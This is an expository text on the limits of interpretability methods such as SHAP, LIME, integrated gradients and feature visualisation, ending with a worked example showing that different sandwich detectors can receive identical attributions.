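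The sign of a SHAP value can mislead about the direction of a feature's effect even if the model is perfect. Suppose each year of schooling raises salary by 1,000, the average person has 13 years, and the model has learned this exactly. Someone with 10 years gets a SHAP value of 1,000 × (10 − 13) = −3,000. A researcher who concludes from the minus sign that schooling lowers salaries has the effect backwards. Ragodos and colleagues simulated data with simple linear effects and found that SHAP and LIME often got the direction of an effect wrong, even with independent features and accurate models. Dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average helps, and gives the correct 1,000 in the salary example, but it does not solve the problem in general. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions only to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

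An attribution can also have the right sign for the model but mislead about cause and effect. For example, a test for diabetes might use a blood sugar reading, which goes up with the disease but also after a meal. A good model would subtract the effect of the meal, so a recent meal would lower the predicted risk and get a negative attribution, but this would not mean that eating protects against diabetes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs a diabetes problem in which Shapley values suggest a misleading negative association, and argues that measuring importance correctly requires causal knowledge.

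Medical researchers use SHAP heavily. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis, 64 studies reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. Most of them ranked features across all patients, and few connected the explanation to a treatment decision. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not show that improving it would raise the chance of a birth. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* is less careful, and credits an earlier study with having "revealed" through SHAP a dose-effect relationship between heavy metals and heart disease. SHAP can show that a model's predicted risk rises with the measured exposure, but the same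 pattern would appear if people with high exposure were also older or smoked more and the model lacked good measurements of age or smoking.

Correlated measurements make SHAP values harder to interpret. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP may divide credit arbitrarily between measurements such as systolic and mean blood pressure. With interventional removal, much of this arbitrariness comes from the model's training. Two models can predict equally well even if one relies on systolic pressure and the other on mean pressure, and SHAP may describe both correctly. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2024) found that the explanations for a heart attack classifier depended heavily on the type of model as well as on correlations among the features.

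The Bank of England staff analysis of June 2026, which tested SHAP alongside LIME, shows that even weak correlation between features can distort their ranking. Cickovic and Serafino made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and repeated the test 500 times with four types of model, from linear regression to a neural network. In the correlated version, the median correlation between two features was about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect moved up. In some runs, the ranking was negatively related to the true one.

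Some of this error may come from the models instead of SHAP, but either way it would mislead a bank that wants to know what drives defaults. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features and reporting one attribution per group. They think conditional SHAP is too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use, and would rather analysts changed the model's inputs in structured ways and observed how its output changed.

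Both agreement and disagreement between attribution methods are hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between six methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is to be expected because the methods define importance differently. Agreement may be more misleading. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method to features inside a network, extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that separates activations into many features). In one part of the network, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects the researchers measured when they changed the features.

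## Feature visualisation: images made to excite part of a network

Unlike saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, which start from a given input, feature visualisation starts from a unit inside the network. It uses optimisation to make an image that activates the unit strongly, and people read this image as evidence of what the unit responds to in general. Erhan and colleagues introduced the core technique, activation maximisation, in a 2009 report, but the best-known images come from a later version that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described in *Feature Visualization*. They worked on GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a blog post of the same title, Google Research (2017) announced that it could visualise what every neuron in this network detects.

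That claim holds only if the patterns in the images come from the network and not the optimisation procedure. It also requires that people can tell from an image of extreme activation how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

### Climbing the gradient

Training changes the weights of a network to suit the photographs. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image:

1. Choose what to increase, such as the activation of one neuron, the average activation of a channel, or a class score.
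2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the network on the image and use backpropagation to find how the activation changes with each pixel value.
4. Shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then return to step 3.

If $a(x)$ is the activation on image $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

A gradient map uses the same kind of gradient but computes it once, at a real photograph. In feature visualisation, the program follows the gradient for thousands of steps (2,560 for most of the images in the paper *Feature Visualization*). Most of those images are made to excite a whole channel, which applies the same filter at every position, so the pattern tends to fill the picture.

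The nine-pixel network from the section on gradient maps has weights of 4 for the top-left corner, 2 for the centre, 1 for the pixels above and below the centre, −1 for the pixel to the right of the centre, and 0 for the rest. As long as the score starts above zero, the procedure turns the four pixels with positive weights white and the one with a negative weight black. The other four keep their random starting values because they don't affect the score. The weighted sum rises to 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the network subtracts 1, giving a score of 7, compared with 1.8 for the original image. The finished picture shows which pixels raise the score, but the corner is no whiter than the other three, although its weight is two to four times as large.

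### Why the raw image looks like static

On a real network, the same procedure gives an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to very strongly. Tuning the step size does not remove them. If the program runs long enough, something recognisable usually appears as well, but the noise dominates.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert said they did not fully understand what causes the static, but they thought the network's architecture was an important part of it. Pooling layers, and convolutions that skip positions, send more gradient back to some pixels than to their neighbours. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, and every step adds a little of it to the image. The static also seems closely related to the adversarial changes that make a network mislabel a photograph.

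The static is a valid answer to the question of which image activates the unit most, but researchers reject it because they want to know how the unit responds to photographs. Nothing in the objective keeps the image similar to a photograph, so each remedy, called a regulariser, adds an assumption about what images should look like.

### Penalties, jitter and a different set of coordinates

A frequency penalty makes rapid changes between neighbouring pixels costly. The program then maximises

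$$a(x) - \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Blurring the image a little after each step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress the static, but they also suppress real edges, which are rapid changes too. A bilateral filter, which blurs smooth areas and preserves edges, is slightly better.

Jitter and rotation work differently. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so that it looks for an image with a high activation on average over these small transformations $T$:

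$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[a(T(x))\big]$$

A dog's head is still recognisable after a shift of a few pixels, but a checkerboard that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's pooling grid loses its effect. Even small transformations were very effective at suppressing such patterns. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, followed by a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

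The third remedy changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cover the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and also removed the usual correlations between colours. They then adjusted the rescaled waves instead of the pixels. If $s_f$ is the scale for frequency $f$ and $z_f$ the rescaled coordinate, the strength of that wave in the image is $s_f z_f$. A plain gradient step then changes it by

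$$\eta\, s_f^2\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_f}$$

where $x_f = s_f z_f$. With $s_f = 1/f$, a wave of ten times the frequency moves only a hundredth as far for the same gradient, so broad shapes form before fine texture does.

Unlike adding a penalty, changing the coordinates leaves every image's activation unchanged, so the best image is still the same. But the search never reaches that image in practice, so the coordinates affect which image it produces. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also favours a different kind of picture. With all other regularisers switched off, it still seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

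### Realism that comes from the prior

The most realistic images come from learned priors, which are models of what photographs look like. In one version, a generator network $G$ trained on photographs turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image, and the program searches for the list that maximises $a(G(z))$. The search can therefore produce only images that $G$ can generate.

*Feature Visualization* warns that, with such a prior, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. In the example where every mug in the collection stands on a wooden table, one unit might respond only to wood grain. A generator trained on this collection would rarely have had to draw a wooden table without a mug, so its image for the unit would probably show a mug on a table. Most viewers would conclude that the unit detects mugs, even though the mug came from the generator.

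Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the methods on a spectrum by strength of regularisation. With no regulariser, the image looks like static. With the strongest possible one, the search can return only photographs from the dataset, which contain all of its coincidental correlations. Weak regularisers avoid these misleading correlations but give images less connected to the inputs the network receives in use. A more realistic image is therefore not stronger evidence about the unit, and may be weaker.

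### Dogs or snouts: photographs against synthetic images

A simpler way to study a unit is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate it most, often called dataset examples. For unit 240 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, these photographs show animal faces, while the synthetic image consists of snouts. Nearly every snout in the photographs belongs to a face, so someone who saw only the photographs couldn't tell which of the two activates the unit, and might call it a dog detector. *Feature Visualization* uses this example to show how optimisation separates the cause of the activation from things that merely accompany it. For three other units in the same layer, the photographs suggest baseballs, clouds and buildings, while the synthetic images suggest stripes, fluffiness and sky, respectively.

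The snout image is good evidence that a pattern of snouts can activate the unit without a complete face. It does not rule out that eyes and fur in a photograph might also add to the activation or take the place of a hidden snout. Covering the snouts and then the eyes in the same photographs would test this directly.

Synthetic images can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a unit. Unit 143 in the same layer is an example. Its synthetic image has eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. To check for other possibilities, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards them for being different:

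$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{p} h_i(p)\,h_j(p)$$

Here $h_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. The table $G$ therefore records which channels are active in the same places, and $C$ is higher when the tables for different images are less alike. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they shared the texture of fur. The top photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to those of dog fur.

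The spoon is better evidence than most of the dog photographs because it has fur-like texture without a dog. Another advantage of photographs is that a researcher can look at those that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all. The diversity term can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or mix things that a person would keep apart. For example, for a unit that responds to balls, it does not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls.

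### Units that respond to several unrelated things

Sometimes the diverse images have nothing obvious in common. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, they show cats, foxes and cars. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that these units begin to appear one layer earlier, in mixed4d, and advises readers to check diverse images and photographs before naming a unit.

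Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, returned to unit 55 and described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The earlier description had included foxes but not legs, so even specialists may describe the same unit differently. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cats and cars share some subtle feature, because the images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Even if a pair of eyes resembles a pair of headlights, that would not explain the response to legs.

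Polysemantic units make it hard to explain a network unit by unit. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that such units arise because a network spreads each feature over many units to fit more features into a limited number of units. They called this superposition. If so, no image made to excite a single unit could isolate one feature, however good the regulariser. In *PURE*, Dreyer (2024) tries to split a polysemantic unit into purer features according to which parts of the network are active when the unit responds.

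### Combining visualisation with attribution

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined feature visualisation with attribution in interactive diagrams, because an image of a unit does not show whether the unit affects the network's answer. For a given photograph, the diagrams show a picture of each active channel in place of its number, along with an estimate of the channel's effect on a class score. The estimate is the channel's activation multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation.

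For a photograph where the labels in question were "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", several channels that seemed to detect floppy ears favoured the Labrador, while those that seemed to detect pointy ears favoured the cat. One of the channels that most favoured "tiger cat" over "Labrador retriever" raised the cat's score by only 0.30 but lowered the Labrador's by 1.24. It worked mainly as evidence against the dog, which nobody could have learned from its picture. The diagrams also showed that, oddly, activations at the dog's lower snout supported "tennis ball" and "Granny Smith", perhaps because many dogs in the training photographs were carrying balls.

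These diagrams come closer than a heatmap to showing what mattered as well as where. They also have the weaknesses of both feature visualisation and attribution. "Floppy ear" is a person's interpretation of a synthetic image, and multiplying an activation by a gradient is a local approximation that can fail when the score is saturated. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says there is reason to think that no existing attribution method is quite right.

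A layer also has hundreds of channels, and inspecting all those with small effects would take hours. The 2018 diagrams used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as a sum of a few non-negative patterns, to reduce these channels to a few groups. The groups were easier to take in, but the program had to compute new ones for each photograph.

### Do the images help people predict a unit's activation?

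People who understand what a unit responds to should be able to predict which photographs will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with units from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). In each trial of the first experiment, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made with the 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet.

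Ten people familiar with convolutional networks were tested on 45 units. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other units, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs when the references were presented as in the first experiment. With one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people. The first experiment also found no significant difference between random units and units picked because their visualisations looked easy to interpret, which is some evidence against the suspicion that published images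 are unrepresentative.

Synthetic images are clearly informative, but less so than the photographs Borowski and colleagues used as a simple baseline. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these images identify the relevant feature more precisely.

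The reply is reasonable, but the task does not require a precise idea of what a unit detects. Someone who believes that the snout unit detects whole dogs would still correctly choose the dog photograph. The test photographs also came from the two extremes of each unit's activation, which makes the choice easier than it would be for most photographs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that does require precision. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For the snout unit, they would need to know that a dog with a covered ear activates it more than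 a dog with a covered snout.

The main experiment used 323 online workers, and two of the researchers also did the task as experts. Each worker saw one of five kinds of reference:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, although they are supposed to be good at isolating the cause. Much of the accuracy also required no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast.

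Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers. The task itself may be partly responsible, since a square of fixed size can't neatly cover every feature and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Results also varied a lot between units. Most people chose correctly for one with a visible yellow-and-black pattern, but they were close to chance for many others. The 68% average therefore combines some visualisations that are quite useful with many that are nearly useless, and a reader who sees only the image may not know which kind it is.

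### Single units against learned dictionaries

If superposition is common, the fault may lie with the choice of single units rather than with the images. Dictionary learning looks for better building blocks. It represents a layer's activations $h$ as

$$h \approx Dz$$

where each column of $D$ is a pattern of activation across many units, and only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero for any one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, traces this idea to research on the brain and on signal processing in the 1990s. Sparse autoencoders are one modern version.

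Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single units with dictionary elements in an experiment modelled on that of Borowski and colleagues. The experiment had 481 participants and used 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, learned ten dictionary elements from the layer's activations using non-negative matrix factorisation (as in the 2018 diagrams), and picked the element that was most often the strongest. All the reference images were photographs, so the experiment tests the choice of building block, not the quality of synthetic images.

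The first experiment had a flaw that probably affected the earlier studies too. If the strongly activating references all show fish and the weakly activating ones all show monkeys, a participant can rule out the test photograph of a monkey without noticing what the unit responds to. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating photographs from the same or related categories.

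| Experiment | Single units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary elements did better than the single units in every comparison, and their accuracy increased in deeper layers. By the same activation-times-gradient estimate, they also affected the networks' class scores at least as much as the single units did, so the gain did not come from choosing patterns the networks ignore.

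ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 when the networks were compared using dictionary elements, but there was no significant difference using single units. This casts doubt on earlier rankings of networks, which relied on single units.

An improvement of 4 to 9 points is useful but modest. People still chose wrongly in 15% to 19% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Colin and colleagues say they only partly removed the problem with categories. High accuracy also shows only that people can see what a group of photographs has in common, and as with dogs and snouts, this may not be what drives the activation.

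### What a maximum leaves open

Knowing where a function is highest tells you little about its other values. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) based an experiment and a proof on this point in *Don't trust your eyes*. In the experiment, they made feature visualisations for InceptionV1's class scores and ran them through the network. If the image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

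For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a visualisation and those for photographs of the same category. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualisations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the layers that scored near 0, an image made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be.

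Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This is a serious result for complete class images, because the network processed them differently from photographs even in layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Differences in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a synthetic cat may well have odd colours and edges. The experiment tested only visualisations made for units in the last layer, where the researchers knew what each unit should respond to. It doesn't show that an image of a curve or a snout, made for a unit much nearer the input, fails in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

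The proof treats a unit as a function $f$ that gives each image a number between 0 and 1. It assumes an ideal visualisation, which supplies the images with the lowest and highest activation and the activations themselves:

$$\Phi(f) = \big(x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}\big)$$

A user then applies some rule $D$ to predict the unit's activation on every other image. One rule needs no insight at all. It always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and so is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ there is another function $f'$ with the same visualisation, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

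$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Two units can share the images that excite them most and least, yet on a third image one can be close to its maximum and the other close to its minimum. Any single prediction for that third image must then be badly wrong for one of them.

Suppose two units in a network respond to snouts and fur. Let $s$ be 1 if a snout is visible and 0 if not, and let $t$ be the same for fur. The first unit computes $0.9s + 0.1t$ and the second computes $0.1s + 0.9t$. Both reach their maximum of 1 for a furry snout and their minimum of 0 when neither feature is present, so their ideal visualisations are identical. On a photograph of a spoon with a fur-like texture, the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9.

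The theorem still holds if the user knows that the function is a neural network trained in the usual way. Geirhos and colleagues proved similar results for several simpler kinds of function. The user cannot even be sure of telling whether an activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum, a much easier question, unless they know that the function changes slowly enough from image to image. Full prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

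This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but trained networks may rarely contain the awkward functions that the proof relies on. The 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured also shows that people do learn something from synthetic images. The theorem concerns one maximum and one minimum, so it does not directly cover a set of diverse images or photographs with moderate activations. However, it applies regardless of how someone finds the extreme image, so looking only at the single most activating photograph gives no better guarantee than looking at a synthetic image.

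### Visualisations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept much of this, because they do not propose relying on the images alone. *Feature Visualization* says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. In *Zoom In*, synthetic images provide only one of seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. Olah and colleagues also looked at photographs that activated these units strongly or moderately. They drew artificial curves with different angles and bends, and found that each unit responded only near its expected orientation and not to straight lines or sharp corners. As they rotated a photograph, one unit's activation fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose. The other three arguments come from the weights that connect the units.

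Olah and colleagues say that the synthetic image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the unit more active. This is a little too strong, because regularisers also influence the image. Even without them, the link would only be between the unit and this synthetic image, and further tests would have to show that the same pattern activates the unit in photographs. The artificial curves are such a test, because they could have proved the description wrong. Olah and colleagues still accept that the units may occasionally respond to something else.

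Test images of curves are easy to draw, but those of dog heads are much harder. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an image generator instead. Their program groups the photographs that activate a unit most and finds phrases that describe each group. It then generates images from each phrase and measures how reliably they activate the unit. For one unit in ResNet-18, the program found the phrases "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Images generated from the first phrase had an activation rate of 0.26, compared with 0.98 for the second, so the first description failed the test.

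In ResNet-50, their method's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Some of that lead arises because the method discards descriptions that fail this same test. Using a generator also reintroduces the problem of learned priors. Given the prompt "a curly dense coat", it will usually draw a whole dog, so a unit that responds to snouts could pass the test for fur.

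## The sandwich classifier: evidence that fits several detectors

Suppose a network labels photographs of sandwiches correctly. The heatmap for one of these photographs covers the sandwich, and a synthetic image made to raise the "sandwich" score shows bread and filling. Simonyan and colleagues presented both kinds of picture together in 2013. The network might be responding to bread, to layered textures or, if the heatmap is misleading, to the plates that sandwiches come on, though most people would conclude from these pictures that it detects sandwiches. This example is invented, and it is small enough that we can work out every attribution exactly.

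Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* describes a similar problem in radiology. A heatmap that highlights a hip joint does not show whether the model used the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how much of it the socket covers.

A real sandwich case comes from a language model, GPT2-Small. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features of such models, lists one with two machine-written descriptions, "references to food items commonly found in sandwiches" and "references to types of buns or sandwich elements". These lead to different predictions for a text about ham. Another feature listed there raises the model's score for "bread" (0.89) about as much as for "sandwich" (0.82), so these numbers don't show which of the two it represents.

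### Three detectors with the same attributions

Let $b$ be 1 if bread is visible in a photograph and 0 if not, and let $f$ and $p$ be the same for filling and plate. All three are 1 in the photograph to explain. Here are three possible detectors, none of which uses the plate:

| Detector | Score | Bread and filling | Bread only | Filling only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $bf$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
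| Either | $b + f - bf$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | $(b + f)/2$ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A lone loaf therefore scores 0, 1 or ½, depending on the detector. Only the "both" detector comes close to what people mean by detecting sandwiches. The "either" detector would label every loaf in a bakery a sandwich.

With a baseline where everything is absent, the bread's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes before the filling and what it adds when it comes after. With "both", the bread adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. With "either", it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, and with "average" it adds ½ each time. The bread and the filling therefore each get ½ in all three detectors, and the plate gets 0.

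Integrated gradients fades in the whole photograph at once, so $b = f = p = \alpha$, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1. If the formulas also hold for half-faded bread, the bread's attributions for "both", "either" and "average" are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 \tfrac12\, d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

So integrated gradients also gives (½, ½, 0) for every detector.

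If LIME counts all altered copies equally, its weight for the bread is the difference between two averages:

| Detector | Average with bread | Average without bread | Weight of bread | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | ½ | 0 | ½ | −¼ |
| Either | 1 | ½ | ½ | ¼ |
| Average | ¾ | ¼ | ½ | 0 |

The intercepts (the constants in LIME's formula) differ across the three detectors, but LIME's pictures show only the weights. Checking how well the surrogate fits would distinguish "average", which the surrogate matches exactly, from the other two. For "both" and "either", the surrogate is wrong by ¼ on every copy, so the size of the error can't separate them.

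LIME's usual weighting, which gives more weight to copies close to the original, separates the detectors when there are few regions. If a copy's weight halves with each hidden region, as in the earlier mug example, the bread gets ⅔ with "both", ⅓ with "either" and ½ with "average". With many regions, the difference almost disappears. In a photograph with 60 superpixels, where the bread is one and the filling another, the default kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe gives the bread a weight of about 0.51 with "both" and 0.49 with "either". With 1,000 random copies, the sampling error in each weight is about 0.016, so one run on each detector could easily put the two weights in the wrong order.

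The three methods that agree on (½, ½, 0) are mathematically related, so their agreement is not three independent pieces of evidence. Sundararajan and Najmi explained in 2019 that, if the score is smooth, cutting every feature into many tiny steps and computing Shapley values for the steps leads to integrated gradients. In 2021 Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's weights for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. The overlap (Jaccard index) between the two methods' top five superpixels was 0.99 for a very small network and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. We should therefore expect some agreement between these methods whichever detector the network has learned.

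### One number per ingredient

Shapley values hide interactions, as Anna and Ben's earnings showed and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes. The technical note *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) gives the general reason, which goes back to a 1963 result by the economist John Harsanyi. Any score can be written as a sum of contributions from sets of features, where a set contributes only if all its members are present. The Shapley value divides each set's contribution equally among its members.

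With "both", the pair of bread and filling contributes 1, so each ingredient gets ½. With "either", bread and filling each contribute 1, but the pair contributes −1 because the second ingredient adds nothing, so each gets 1 − ½ = ½. With "average", the pair contributes nothing, and each ingredient gets its own ½.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) has a similar example with the function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where the three features are independent and have mean zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, although changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ moves the output twice as much as changing $X_1$.

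One remedy is to report a number for each pair of features as well. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes one such number: a feature's Shapley value when the other feature is always present minus its value when the other is absent. For bread and filling, this gives 1 − 0 = 1 with "both", 0 − 1 = −1 with "either" and ½ − ½ = 0 with "average", so the number distinguishes the three detectors when there are only two ingredients.

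With three ingredients, different detectors can again have the same Shapley values, and even the same pairwise interaction indices. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses majority votes to show that a pairwise index can miss interactions. For example, a detector could look for bread, filling and sauce, and score 1 if at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. Without the sauce, the score is 1 only if both bread and filling are visible, which is an interaction of 1. With the sauce, either one is enough, which is an interaction of −1. The Shapley interaction index averages the two and gives 0, and the same holds for every other pair. A detector that adds ⅓ for each visible ingredient also has an index of 0 for every pair, and each ingredient's Shapley value is ⅓ for both detectors. But if only the bread is visible, the majority detector scores 0 and the additive one scores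 ⅓.

One could record the score for every combination, but while three ingredients have only 8 combinations, 60 superpixels have about $10^{18}$. However, *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites a proof that AND and OR interactions can always reproduce a model's outputs on masked copies, and evidence that only a few of these interactions are large in most deep networks. If so, a short list of interactions might describe fairly accurately how the score depends on which regions are visible, but it would not show what the network detects within a region.

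### What gradients and occlusion add

Gradients and occlusion do separate the three detectors. With "both", the gradient for bread is $f$, which is 1 in the full photograph. With "either" it is $1 - f = 0$, and with "average" it is ½. Covering one ingredient lowers the score by exactly the same amounts:

| Detector | Gradient for bread and for filling | Drop from covering one of them | Brightness after rescaling |
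|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The last column matters because programs usually rescale a heatmap to give its brightest pixel full brightness. "Both" and "average" then produce identical pictures. The picture for "either" is completely dark, although this detector uses only bread and filling. A viewer would probably take it for a software error rather than a sign that one ingredient is enough.

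Occlusion does well here because it is close to the deciding test. Covering the filling leaves bread on a plate, and the network's score for that image nearly settles the question about the loaf. Some doubt remains because a real network may respond to the grey patch covering the filling.

A layered-texture detector gives 1 whenever it finds thin stripes of different colours on top of one another. Covering either the bread or the filling destroys the layers, so the score falls to 0. This detector gives the same score as "both" on all eight masked copies of the photograph. Every method that works by hiding the bread, the filling or the plate, including Shapley values, LIME and any interaction index, must therefore give the same result for the two detectors. *Why mechanistic?* (2025), a researcher's blog post, argues more generally that such explanations themselves need explaining, since a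 highlighted patch contains many features.

### When the plate is always there

So far the attributions have at least ruled out the plate. A method that takes the training photographs into account may not. Suppose half of those photographs show bread, filling and a plate, and the other half show none of them. Then a detector that uses only the plate and one that uses only the bread both label every photograph correctly.

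With conditional removal, SHAP starts from the average score, ½. Once one of the three features is known to be present, the others must be too, so the expected score rises to 1. Whichever feature comes first in an order gets ½ and the other two get nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, regardless of which of them the detector uses. The unused monitor in the example from Janzing and colleagues got credit in the same way.

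Interventional removal, which ignores these correlations, is more informative:

| Detector | Conditional (bread, filling, plate) | Interventional (bread, filling, plate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plate only | ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ | 0, 0, ½ |
| Bread only | ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ | ½, 0, 0 |
| Both, either or average | ⅙, ⅙, ⅙ | ¼, ¼, 0 |

Interventional SHAP identifies the plate detector and the bread detector, but still can't distinguish between "both", "either" and "average". As before, it relies on inputs that never occur in the collection, such as bread without a plate.

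A plate detector is plausible because networks do pick up cues of this kind. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news article about research published in 2021, describes an image classifier that could identify categories with over 90% confidence mainly from the borders of the pictures, which are a much less sensible cue than the rim of a plate.

### The argument and its premises

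The sandwich case is an instance of underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts. The argument runs:

1. High test accuracy shows that the network's rule gives correct answers on photographs like the test ones, and little about other photographs.
2. A heatmap shows where in one photograph the evidence lies, but not which property of that region counts or how the regions combine.
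3. A synthetic image shows one input that gets a high score.
4. Several detectors fit all of this evidence but disagree on other photographs.

Therefore the evidence does not determine which detector the network has learned.

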